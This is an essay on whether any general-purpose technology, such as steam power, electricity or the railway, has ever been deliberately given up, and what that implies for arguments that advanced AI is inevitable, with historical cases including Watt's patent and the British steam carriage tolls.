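# General-purpose technologies and whether any has ever been forgone

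## What is a general-purpose technology, and what would forgoing one mean?

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of an economy, keeps improving, and makes many further inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Economists took up the term in the early 1990s while trying to explain why whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few inventions. It has since spread into debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because many people expect AI to be the next general-purpose technology.

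In those debates, people often use the term to argue that humanity has never deliberately given up a general-purpose technology it could have had, and so will not give up advanced AI either. The historical claim can be checked case by case, but the result depends heavily on definitions. A strict definition of "general-purpose technology" includes three technologies and a generous one about two dozen, and "given up" can mean anything from a worldwide renunciation to a rule about car brakes.

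### Who makes the claim

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the bluntest version. It argues that when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, people may manage to delay or regulate it, but "forgoing the technology entirely seems to be beyond our capabilities." The essay never uses the term general-purpose technology and instead discusses technologies with large and irreplaceable advantages. One of its main examples, nuclear weapons, has a single use. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs with AI, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have a stake in the answer.

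Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, makes a broader claim but allows for exceptions. In *The Coming Wave*, he and Bhaskar argue that "almost every foundational technology", from pickaxes to planes, becomes cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads widely. They think moratoriums on new technologies are unlikely to work, because states and companies would have to give up something of great strategic and commercial value on their own. But they end their opening chapter by insisting that containment must be possible. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book calls this sort of spread "the default", and people can in principle override a default.

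The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes a similar position, arguing from a count of historical bans. The one-sentence claim combines Mechanize's unqualified conclusion with Suleyman's class of technologies, which makes it stronger than the claim in either text.

### Three marks, then six

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, gave the concept its standard form. They pictured the technologies of any period as a tree, with a few basic ones at the top and the many industries that use them below. A general-purpose technology, at the top of the tree, has three features. It is pervasive, because many industries need the generic function it performs. It can keep improving for a long time. It also has innovational complementarity, meaning that progress in the technology makes research in the industries using it more productive, and vice versa.

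The generic function of the steam engine, and then of the electric motor, was continuous rotary motion. For electronics it was binary logic, and the improvement can be seen in the number of components on an integrated circuit, which rose from a handful in the early 1960s to over a hundred thousand in the early 1980s and a million by the early 1990s.

Innovational complementarity is the least obvious of the marks, and the electric motor shows how it works. In a steam-powered factory, a central shaft drove each machine through belts, so managers had to arrange the machines by how much power they drew and how near the shaft they needed to be. Once each machine could have its own small motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Redesigning the factory this way brought a larger gain than the cheaper power did. Each industry that found a new use for motors also gave their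 makers a reason to improve them, and better motors made further uses worth inventing.

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the maker of a general-purpose technology captures only part of what its users gain, and the users capture only part of the value their own inventions add to the technology. Neither side can predict well what the other will invent next. If they deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late". A general-purpose technology can therefore arrive slowly without anybody having tried to hold it back, so a slow arrival is not evidence of restraint.

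In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey later expanded the three marks into six characteristics and used electricity as a test case.

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of others that support it. Cheap generation gave firms a reason to build transmission networks and power stations, and steam and hydroelectric generation developed alongside.
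2. It enables a second cluster of inventions, many of them impossible or uneconomic without it. The motor attached to a single machine helped prepare the way for Ford's assembly line. Washing machines, refrigerators and eventually computers also depend on electricity.
3. Some of those inventions change society and politics as well as the economy. The assembly line produced the family car, and the family car helped to produce the suburb.
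4. It has no close substitutes. Without electricity, semaphore and a fast postal service could stand in for the telephone, but nothing could stand in for the internet.
5. It has a wide array of applications across the economy. A list of what stops working in a city-wide power cut gives a fair idea of the range.
6. It starts crude and grows. People had studied electricity and magnetism for some two hundred years before the telegraph, and general electric power came later still.

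Effects on national productivity are deliberately left out of the six characteristics. Bekar and colleagues say lasers have all six, citing their use in astronomy, shops and hospitals, but lasers fitted so well into the existing economy that they caused no visible upheaval. Making upheaval part of the definition would settle in advance whether general-purpose technologies always cause it.

Under the sixth characteristic, whether a technology counts as general-purpose depends on when it is assessed. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one in 1990, and no particular year in between marks the change. Some technologies never become general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues observe that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential, but that engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread. Such a technology is a candidate general-purpose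 technology, meaning that people expected it to become general-purpose but it has not clearly done so.

### Why some lists have three members and others 24

Writers on economic growth often list only a few general-purpose technologies. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) pairs each industrial revolution with one technology (steam power, electricity, and information and communication technology) and treats AI as a likely addition. Some scholars are stricter and doubt that even information technology qualifies.

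Bekar and colleagues prefer a long list of general-purpose technologies, and two choices make it long. First, they include both technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and technologies with roughly one use that most of the economy relies on, such as railways, which move people and goods. This lets them count the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship, the motor vehicle and the airplane. Second, they allow more than one general-purpose technology per era, because they want to study how these technologies compete and combine, as when steam took over from the water wheel and electricity from steam.

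The same three economists set out the long list in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. In rough historical order it contains:

- the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze and iron;
- the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing;
- the steam engine, the factory system, the railway and the iron steamship;
- the internal combustion engine, electricity, the motor vehicle, the airplane and mass production;
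- the computer, lean production, the internet and biotechnology.

That makes 23 of the 24. Versions of the list differ on the remaining one: one version lists nanotechnology and another lists money. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Suleyman also counts 24 general-purpose technologies that have already spread around the world, with a twenty-fifth now on its way.

The long list includes materials such as bronze, machines such as the steam engine, and ways of organising a factory such as lean production. A government could conceivably ban steam engines, but it is harder to say what a ban on the factory system would have forbidden. A list of three technologies, all from the last three centuries, leaves few places to look for an exception to the historical claim. The long list offers more, because it covers some ten thousand years and includes technologies, such as printing,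 that particular societies did restrict.

### Field's objection

Alexander Field, an economic historian, doubts that general-purpose technologies form a coherent class. Bekar and colleagues quote his 2011 criticisms and respond to them. Field first objects that a technology's range of uses need not match its importance. The cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but hardly improved on what people had before. He also questions whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to support general lessons. Finally, he accuses the theorists of careless history because some of them credited the dynamo with making commercial electricity possible, whereas he credits the steam turbine.

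The felt-tipped pen has plenty of close substitutes, so it lacks the fourth characteristic. The cotton gin is a special-purpose technology (one with a single use or a few closely related uses), and the theory allows such technologies to have large effects. Bekar and colleagues concede that their earlier book relied too heavily on one machine and one date, 1867, in its treatment of the dynamo. They now describe a general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge that no single device contains.

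They defend the category's coherence on pragmatic grounds, accepting that it hides many differences between technologies but finding it useful in models of economic growth. Technologies lie on a continuum from very specific to very general, and the category covers those at the general end. Economists similarly sort industries into monopolies and oligopolies, although no natural boundary separates the two.

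That is a reasonable defence of a tool for modelling growth, but it gives less support to a historical generalisation. If steam, electricity and computing shared little besides their breadth of use, we could infer little about computing or AI from the fact that nobody renounced steam or electricity, because the reasons might have been different each time. Predicting that the next general-purpose technology will also be hard to refuse requires that it share whatever made the earlier ones hard to refuse, and the six characteristics do not by themselves establish that.

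There is also no agreed way to measure whether a technology is general-purpose. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tried using patents, reasoning that if electricity was so general, later patents from many different industries should cite electrical ones. They found that electrical patents scored lower on generality than chemical ones, and concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues reply that the inventor of a vacuum cleaner does not cite electricity in the patent, and that almost every activity in a rich country used electricity between 1976 and 2002, the period of the citations. Their reply is convincing, but it leaves the classification to historical judgement. They add that a historian can show that a technology has the six characteristics, but that failing to find them proves nothing. A technology that people abandoned early would never have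 had the chance to display them, so the claim that no general-purpose technology has ever been forgone may be partly circular.

### Five different things that "giving up" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether any general-purpose technology has been forgone comes from what "forgo" is taken to mean. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt on his publisher's website, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage, which covers almost everything a government might do. His examples are mostly of inventors who could not foresee how people would use their inventions. Edison, for instance, meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, but customers wanted music. These examples show that inventors have little control over how their inventions are used, but not whether a society could have refused the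 phonograph.

Writers disagree about whether nuclear weapons show that a technology can be restricted. According to a critical review in Raspberry Pi Magazine, Suleyman regards them as the only technology that anyone has successfully restricted. Barnett and colleagues cite them as proof that restriction fails, because many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Both can be right, since states have limited who holds the weapons without giving them up. To avoid this confusion, five outcomes need separate names.

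Forgoing a technology, in the strict sense, means deliberately deciding not to develop or use it when people could have had it. The decision must also take effect worldwide and last. Human cloning comes closest to an agreed example. Barnett and colleagues accept that it "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their thesis, but note that it has been feasible for only about one human generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. It is also a special-purpose technology, so it is not a counterexample to the claim about general-purpose ones.

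A durable slowing is a weaker outcome, in which a deliberate restriction holds back a technology's progress or spread for about a generation (25 years or more) but doesn't end it. The usual example is nuclear power in the United States. According to Barnett and colleagues, heavy regulation brought it close to an end, though the plants never disappeared. How much of the decline regulation explains is contested.

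A local ban can last for centuries and still fall short of forgoing a technology. The Ottoman Empire took almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic characters (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010, *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*). It adopted new military technology quickly. Meanwhile, the press spread fairly rapidly through Europe, beyond the sultan's authority.

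In displacement, a technology declines because a better or cheaper one replaces it, not because anyone renounces it. Electric motors, for example, supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing at the turn of the twentieth century and over 80% by 1930, mostly replacing steam. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect every general-purpose technology to end this way, once improvements become hard to find and science opens up something better. Old ones will therefore keep falling out of use, but this is not evidence about whether people can choose to forgo one.

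Through ordinary safety regulation, governments change how people use a technology but assume they will keep using it. Licensing drivers and inspecting brakes, for example, may make cars more expensive, but a state that does so expects people to go on driving. Most of what governments do about dangerous technologies is of this kind.

### The test for a case

Real cases do not always fit a single category. The slowdown of nuclear power in the United States, for example, is both local and durable. Five questions are enough to classify most cases.

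Forgoing a technology requires a decision by somebody, though not necessarily a single authority; many governments acting separately could together refuse it worldwide. A technology has not been forgone if it stalled because its makers and users failed to coordinate, in the way Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe.

People can forgo a technology only if it is available to them, meaning that they could build it. Hydrogen fuel cells don't meet this condition, since engineers tried and fell short. The best evidence of availability is usually that somebody else was already using the technology, which is why the Ottoman case is informative. Availability is much harder to establish for a technology that everyone stopped working on at an early stage.

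A technology counts as forgone only if the decision against it holds everywhere, or at least everywhere with the means to build it. A rule that binds only one empire leaves its rivals free to keep developing the technology.

Twenty-five years is a convenient but arbitrary threshold for calling a slowing durable. It excludes episodes like the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years, according to Barnett and colleagues. Forgoing a technology ought to meet a higher standard than slowing it, and for recent cases such as human cloning, we can say only that the restraint has held so far.

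When a country appears to forgo a technology, the explanation may be that it has a substitute. A country that builds fewer nuclear plants can still get electricity from coal, gas or hydropower. It gives up little, so its restraint is weak evidence that it would give up something it could not replace. This matters most for general-purpose technologies, because Bekar and colleagues define them as having no close substitutes while they remain in that class. If people dropped one after a good replacement had arrived, it was displaced rather than forgone, regardless of its legal status at the time.

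## Why might a technology with many uses be harder to give up?

If most of an economy uses a technology and nothing can replace it, giving it up should be expensive. This is the economic case for thinking that people will find general-purpose technologies harder to forgo than others. It has four premises:

1. Many users lose from a ban, because the technology does a job in many industries.
2. No close substitute exists, so each of those users loses a lot.
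3. Dependent inventions accumulate. Machines, skills and businesses that work only with the technology build up over time, so the loss grows.
4. Adopters outcompete abstainers. A firm or country that holds back falls behind its rivals and comes under pressure to give in.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a special-purpose technology is worth 10 a year to its users, and the best substitute is worth 9. If they give it up, they lose 1 a year. Now suppose another technology is worth 10 a year in each of 40 sectors, where the best substitutes are worth only 5. Giving it up means losing 5 a year in each sector, or 200 in total. In general, the loss is n × (v − s), where n is the number of sectors, v is the technology's value in each, and s is the value of the best substitute.

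The two technologies differ both in how many uses they have and in how good their substitutes are. Varying these separately gives four costs:

| | Substitute worth 9 | Substitute worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One sector | 1 | 5 |
| 40 sectors | 40 | 200 |

Going from one sector to 40 multiplies the loss by 40, and the poorer substitutes multiply it by another five. But having many uses makes a technology hard to give up only if the substitutes are poor. If the substitutes in all 40 sectors were worth 9.9, giving up the technology would lose only 4, less than giving up a one-sector technology whose substitute is worth 5. Giving up a weapon with a single use could lose more than either, if it were worth 500 to a state and the next best weapon were worth 10.

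The third premise implies that the loss from giving up a technology changes over time. In the model of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, more sectors adopt a general-purpose technology as it improves and its price falls. The loss is therefore smallest early on, when nobody can be sure the technology will become general-purpose. Manufacturers put transistors first in hearing aids, then in radios, and later in televisions and computers. By the formula, giving up the transistor would have meant losing little while hearing aids were its only use.

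The formula also leaves out any harm the technology does. If the technology in 40 sectors caused 250 of damage a year, giving it up would leave society 50 better off. The formula leaves out the fourth premise, competitive pressure, as well. A country that abstains alone loses ground to its rivals on top of the 200, but that extra loss disappears if its rivals abstain too. Competitive pressure is therefore a much weaker obstacle to abstaining together than to abstaining alone.

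### Mechanize's argument

Barnett and colleagues argue more broadly, in an essay of October 2025, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and economic incentives lead people to develop it once it becomes possible. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite the barriers people put in its way by banning some technologies and promoting others.

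Barnett and colleagues first point to simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted almost identical telephone designs to the patent office. Barnett and colleagues infer that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

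Barnett and colleagues also point to isolated societies that developed similar technologies. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet both they and the Spanish had irrigated and terraced farmland, street grids around central plazas, the concept of zero, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to evolution, which produced camera-like eyes separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as squid and octopuses.

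Nuclear technology is their main test of whether people can refuse what they have discovered. They argue that states can easily restrict nuclear power because other sources of energy do the same job for a similar price, whereas no conventional weapon comes close to matching a nuclear one. In the worked example's terms, nuclear power has a high s and nuclear weapons have a low one.

The contrast supports the premise about substitutes, but it is little evidence about generality, because nuclear weapons have one use, and so do most of the essay's examples of simultaneous discovery. The essay's cases of failed control are also weaker evidence than they appear. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses to control what printers published. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century to keep the machines to itself, but smugglers took the designs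 abroad, which shows that a valuable secret is hard to keep. The monarchies and Britain wanted to control these technologies rather than give them up, so neither case shows what happens when everyone able to build a technology agrees not to.

The essay concedes that people may be able to delay even a technology with overwhelming advantages, and this matters more than the image of the stream suggests. A delay of 30 years would count as a durable slowing. It could also change who gets the technology first and how well people understand its dangers by then. A society that adopts a technology after a generation of preparation may fare quite differently from one that adopts it at once.

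Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have a commercial stake in this argument. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) puts their company's potential market at about $60 trillion a year, their estimate of what the world's workers earn. Fortune reported that Besiroglu drew criticism for leaving Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group he had co-founded, to start the company. Their interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it didn't produce the argument, since Kevin Kelly had already drawn much the same conclusion from simultaneous invention in his book chapter *Convergence* (2010). According to a review in American Scientist, Kelly also relied on parallels between widely separated ancient societies.

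### Replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies to the essay section by section. His title compares the essay's view of technology to Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones and that societies often converge, but denies that they always do. Mesoamerican societies, for instance, put wheels on toys but never on carts. States and complex bureaucracies never arose in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, where people solved coordination problems in other ways.

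Drago also observes that the essay's claim narrows as it goes on, from the whole course of technology to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. He considers the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because no case can count against it if every technology that people left undeveloped turns out not to have been decisive. The charge is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do give reasons for their classifications that don't depend on the outcome, such as the price of substitutes for nuclear power and the decades that human cloning would take to produce benefits. But they give no measure of "overwhelming" that a reader could apply to a new technology before seeing whether people adopted it.

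His most useful point is that people can create substitutes on purpose. For a long time, nothing could replace fossil fuels at a reasonable price. Governments and investors then paid for renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and it became cheaper as producers gained experience. In the worked example, better substitutes mean a higher s. If s rises from 5 to 9 in 40 sectors, the cost of giving up the original technology falls from 200 to 40. Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of a substitute as a given, but it can also result from how little people have spent on finding one.

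Renewable energy is still an imperfect precedent. The change took decades, and the world continues to burn fossil fuels. If renewables eventually replace them, it will be a case of displacement, although one that governments helped bring about.

Drago thinks Mechanize has a practical reason to call automation inevitable, because few people can do frontier AI research and they may be more willing to help bring automation about if they believe it will happen anyway. He compares this to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to help start one. This may explain why Mechanize's founders published the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Drago also has an interest in the question, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work on behalf of individual people and benefits if readers believe there is an alternative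 to full automation.

Barnett and colleagues also assume that humanity's ability to coordinate will stay about the same. States can now negotiate and inspect in ways that sixteenth-century monarchs could not, and they may improve further. They have cut the number of nuclear warheads far below its Cold War peak, and none has used one in war since 1945, although several still have them. But institutions strong enough to restrain a valuable technology worldwide could take longer to build than the technology itself.

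### Does simultaneous invention show that refusal is impossible?

Simultaneous invention is common among famous inventions but rare among ordinary ones. The economist Matt Clancy reviews attempts to measure it in *How common is independent discovery?* A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that a rival beat them to about 2.5% of their projects. Independent teams duplicated 2.9% of the protein structures that biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017. If the chance of rediscovery were 2 to 3% a year, an idea that its discoverer dropped would have a better than even chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years.

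Ideas that look important in advance attract far more people. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years falls to 12%. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* supports this. Potter looked for independent attempts at about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found more than one serious effort or workable description for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. He often had to judge whether inventors had worked independently, but the rate he found is so much higher than Clancy's that Barnett and colleagues are probably right about the most important inventions.

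Scientific communities that are cut off from each other still diverge in what they study. Clancy describes research showing that during the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share. The titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely worked on. Clancy concludes that many people could discover the most important ideas, but that the details depend much more on who happens to be working on them.

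None of this shows whether people could refuse an invention after thinking of it. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly separates two meanings of "inevitable". The weaker is that somebody will eventually build at least one working example, and the stronger is that the technology will come into general use. Simultaneous invention supports only the weaker sense. Kelly's example is the picture phone, which the German post office demonstrated in 1938 and AT&T sold after the 1964 World's Fair in New York. AT&T never had more than about 500 subscribers and dropped the product ten years later. Video calls have since become ordinary, so the example shows that adoption can come long after invention, but the picture phone failed because customers didn't want it, not because anyone decided to forgo it.

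Potter drew his list from inventions that changed history, so it could not have included a technology that everyone declined to develop. We therefore cannot use the rate of multiple invention among adopted technologies, however high, to work out how many others people turned down.

When several people invent the same technology independently, one inventor's restraint achieves little. If Bell had thrown away his design, Gray would still have had one. But Bell and Gray went to the same patent office, and a single government could have refused them both. Hall and Héroult worked in different countries, so stopping their invention would have required two governments to act. The more independent inventors there are, and the more countries they work in, the more parties must agree to refuse. That makes refusal harder, perhaps much harder, but it does not prove that the parties cannot coordinate.

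### Why generality can slow a technology down

The four premises concern how hard it is to give up a technology that already has many users. Before a technology has many users, its generality can hold it back. The "too little, too late" result in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg explains why.

In one economic model, a single developer decides how much to spend on improving a general-purpose technology, and each industry that uses it decides how much to spend on its own inventions. Progress on either side makes invention on the other more valuable (innovational complementarity), so each would do more if it could count on the other. But in an ordinary market, each side takes the other's efforts as given.

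Changing the price doesn't solve the problem. If the developer sells at cost, users have the right incentive to invent, but the developer earns nothing from its research. If it charges more, users keep less of the value of their own inventions and invent less. It wouldn't help if the developer could charge every user the full value of the technology, because users would then get no return on their own research.

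Suppose an improvement would cost the developer 60 and be worth 3 to each of 40 industries, or 120 in total. If the developer can collect only 1 from each industry, it would receive 40 and lose 20, so it does not make the improvement, even though society would have gained a net 60. The industries then have less reason to invent new uses for the technology, which leaves the developer a smaller market for the next improvement.

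Uncertainty makes this worse, because when neither side can forecast the other's progress, each behaves as if the other will stand still. Computer makers in the early 1990s, by contrast, knew roughly when Intel's next processor would arrive and how powerful it would be, so they could begin designing machines for it.

Large buyers can break the deadlock. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite the common claim that the US Defense Department "built" much of the microelectronics industry in the 1950s and 1960s by promising to buy components well beyond what manufacturers could then make. The Bell telephone system and IBM played a similar role, as railways and steamships had for better materials in the nineteenth century. Binding agreements between developers and users would help too, but every industry would rather another industry took the trouble to make them.

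"Too little" here means less than would be best for society, so a technology can fall short of that standard and still advance quickly, as semiconductors did. The standard counts the benefits of innovation but not its possible dangers. The result also depends on an assumption about how much of the gain the developer captures as quality rises, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider plausible but do not derive.

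If the model is right, having many uses makes an established technology harder to give up but a young one easier to slow. Once dozens of industries depend on a technology, each gives its developers a reason to keep going, and the cost of stopping is high. Early on, losing one large customer leaves the developer with less reason to improve the technology, which makes it less useful to everyone else and may lead some of them to drop it. A government could therefore slow a young general-purpose technology considerably by barring one important industry from using it, or merely by declining to buy it.

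## Were steam power, electricity or the internal combustion engine ever given up or slowed?

Economists often class steam, electricity and the internal combustion engine as general-purpose technologies. No country that had any of the three gave it up altogether. But governments restricted all three, often early on, when a country should lose least by refusing a technology. Most restrictions applied to a single use, such as steam on roads, or to a single territory.

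### Watt's patent and the high-pressure engine

In the Newcomen engine of the early eighteenth century, cold water condensed the steam inside the cylinder, so the cylinder cooled and had to be reheated with every stroke. James Watt saved a great deal of fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel and keeping the cylinder hot. He patented the separate condenser in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. For those 31 years, anyone in Britain who wanted to use one needed permission from Watt and, later, his partner Matthew Boulton.

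Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, an excerpt from their book against patents, argue that Boulton and Watt's patent held steam power back. Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781. It was more efficient than Watt's but needed a separate condenser, which the patent covered, so Boulton and Watt challenged it in court and won in 1799. Arthur Woolf revived the design in 1804. William Murdoch, an employee of Boulton and Watt, developed a high-pressure engine in the early 1780s, but they added the idea to their patent and stopped him from pursuing it. A high-pressure engine can do without a condenser, which makes it light enough to drive a vehicle. Boldrin and Levine estimate that the patent delayed the high-pressure engine by about 16 years.

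They also calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year afterwards. But their estimates imply a total of 5,000 horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 165,000 in 1830, which is growth of about 5% a year in both periods. Steady percentage growth produces larger additions each year with or without a patent, so the contrast is weaker evidence of the patent's effect than it looks.

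Boldrin and Levine have better evidence in fuel efficiency, which they report changed little under the patent and then rose fivefold between 1810 and 1835. But that rise began a decade after the patent had lapsed. Open Source Initiative's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* also blames the patent, reporting that the engines' performance improved by 3.8% a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5% a year from 1814 to 1852. The slower period includes 13 years after the patent lapsed, when anyone could use Watt's condenser. Growth of 3.8% a year for four decades is also a more than fourfold improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the "little" change Boldrin and Levine report.

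Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents*, agree that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800, but attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that the engines were too dangerous. They suggest that Watt's patent may even have hastened the high-pressure engine, because Richard Trevithick took up a supposedly obsolete idea to get around it. MacLeod and Nuvolari (2016), in *Inventive Activities, Patents and Early Industrialisation*, find that rebuttal ingenious but not completely convincing, and cite two earlier studies that found the patent harmful. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license.

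Events after 1800 give the doubters some support. Engineers in Cornwall developed the high-pressure engine, which saved a lot of fuel, and people elsewhere discussed the savings at once. Yet *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) reports that Lancashire continued to prefer Watt's low-pressure engine. Its mill owners were free to switch but mostly did not. The economist Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF essay cites, found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the sectors that used it early were a small part of the economy.

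Parliament meant the patent to reward an inventor, not to discourage steam, and anyone could still build a Newcomen engine. Even if Boldrin and Levine are right about the 16-year delay, it is shorter than the 25 years needed to count as a durable slowing, and it affected only some kinds of steam engine.

### Steam on the roads

Some opponents of steam carriages did want to keep them off the roads. In 1831 a carriage designed by Goldsworthy Gurney ran between Gloucester and Cheltenham for four months. Sir William Molesworth, presenting Gurney's petition to the House of Commons three years later, said it had carried 3,000 people and covered 4,000 miles, at an average of ten miles an hour and half the fare of a stagecoach. He said farming interests were alarmed because they expected steam to replace horses, which would reduce the demand for oats and lower rents. Parliament then hurried through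 local road bills that set tolls on steam carriages at ten to twelve times those on four-horse coaches, according to Hansard for 29 April 1834. Some opponents also obstructed the road. Local Transport History's *The Steam Bus 1833-1923* describes how loose stones strewn across it in June 1831 broke the carriage's back axle.

A Commons committee investigated that year and sided with Gurney. It concluded that steam carriages were safe, would become faster and cheaper than horse-drawn ones, and would do less damage to roads. *Rail Roads and Steam-Carriages* (2017), a transcription of printed reports from the period, records the committee's proposal to suspend the hostile tolls for three years. During that time, a small steam carriage would pay the same toll as a carriage with two horses, and a larger one the same as a coach with four. The committee admitted that its opinion about road damage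 was based more on theory, and perhaps on witnesses with a stake in the outcome, than on experience.

The Commons passed a bill to change the tolls, but the House of Lords rejected it. Hansard records that on 18 July 1836 the Marquess of Salisbury threatened to oppose another bill in the Lords unless a committee first heard from the people it would affect.

In his petition, Gurney called the tolls a prohibition, but he had lost a fortune on his carriages and wanted redress. The historian Evans draws on a detailed study by T. R. Nicholson, who found some truth in the complaint, but also that many major routes had no such tolls and that the problem shrank within a few years. The 1834 debate also suggests that the tolls did not amount to a prohibition. One member told the House that he had ridden in a steam carriage at sixteen and a half miles an hour, and that another carriage ran daily between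 Glasgow and Paisley.

Railways were a bigger obstacle to steam carriages. The geographer Turnock doubts that friendlier road authorities could have established steam on the roads, and has no doubt that railways quickly beat horse-drawn coaches. Travellers who could not go by steam carriage could soon go by steam train, which was a better use of steam.

Steam came back to the roads in the 1850s with the traction engine, a heavy vehicle that hauled loads and drove farm machinery. Parliament regulated these engines in the Locomotive Acts of 1861 and 1865. The 1865 Act limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk ahead with a red flag. Elton Engineering Books' *Locomotives on Roads*, a bookseller's description of an 1873 parliamentary report, calls many of the restrictions "impossibly stringent" and blames public prejudice.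 Parliament may also have had practical motives, since a ten-ton engine could damage a road and frighten horses. It dropped the general requirement for a flag in 1878, and in 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from the walking attendant and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

The walking attendant therefore remained compulsory for 31 years. Britain's loss is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the vehicles that inventors did not build. Farmers and hauliers kept buying traction engines throughout. The Acts also applied to petrol cars, but Karl Benz patented his only in 1886, so the Acts could have delayed cars by ten years at most. Five years is more likely, because French firms began to sell cars regularly only around 1891. The larger loss may have been a light steam carriage for passengers, which British engineers had little reason to develop while the law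 limited it to walking pace.

### Railways in Britain, Austria, Russia and China

Britain's landowners also objected to railways. In December 1830 a meeting at Towcester in Northamptonshire resolved unanimously against the planned line from London to Birmingham. The landowners said the railway would cut farms into awkward pieces and interfere with wells and drainage. They also saw no need for it, since coaches already ran between the two cities at ten miles an hour and canals could carry more heavy goods than anyone wanted to send. In the terms of the earlier worked example, they thought the substitutes were almost as good as the new technology. The House of Lords rejected the railway's bill in 1832 but passed it in 1833, and trains ran the whole way by 1838.

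*Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, uses Austria and Russia as its main examples of absolute monarchies whose rulers blocked industry to protect their own power. According to the book, Emperor Francis I of Austria opposed steam railways because he feared they would bring revolution. The empire's first long railway, between Linz and Budweis, used horses, and its curves and gradients later made it hard to convert to steam. In Russia, the finance minister Egor Kankrin opposed railways partly because they would encourage people to move about, and until 1842 the country had only a short line from St Petersburg to the tsar's palaces.

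The motives may be right, but the dates suggest a modest delay, at least in Austria. Francis's government licensed the Linz line in 1824, before any public railway relied on steam to carry passengers. He died in 1835, his successor's government licensed a steam railway the next year, and trains were running near Vienna by the end of 1837. The first steam railway in the German states had opened only two years earlier. The policy seems to have depended on Francis's own fears, so the delay might have been serious if he had lived another twenty years.

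Russia fell further behind, but Kankrin's opposition explains at most part of the lag. Tsar Nicholas I overruled his minister twice, by allowing the palace line, which opened in 1837, and by ordering a railway from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1842, which took until 1851 to build. Distance, cost and a shortage of capital would have slowed railway building in Russia under any government.

Among these cases, only China's government removed a working railway. A company backed by British merchants bought land between Shanghai and the port of Wusong, saying it wanted to build a road, and opened a railway there in 1876 without the government's permission. A train killed a man that summer. Officials negotiated to buy the line, paid in instalments over a year, and dismantled it in 1877. They shipped the rails to Taiwan for a planned railway, but nobody used them to build it.

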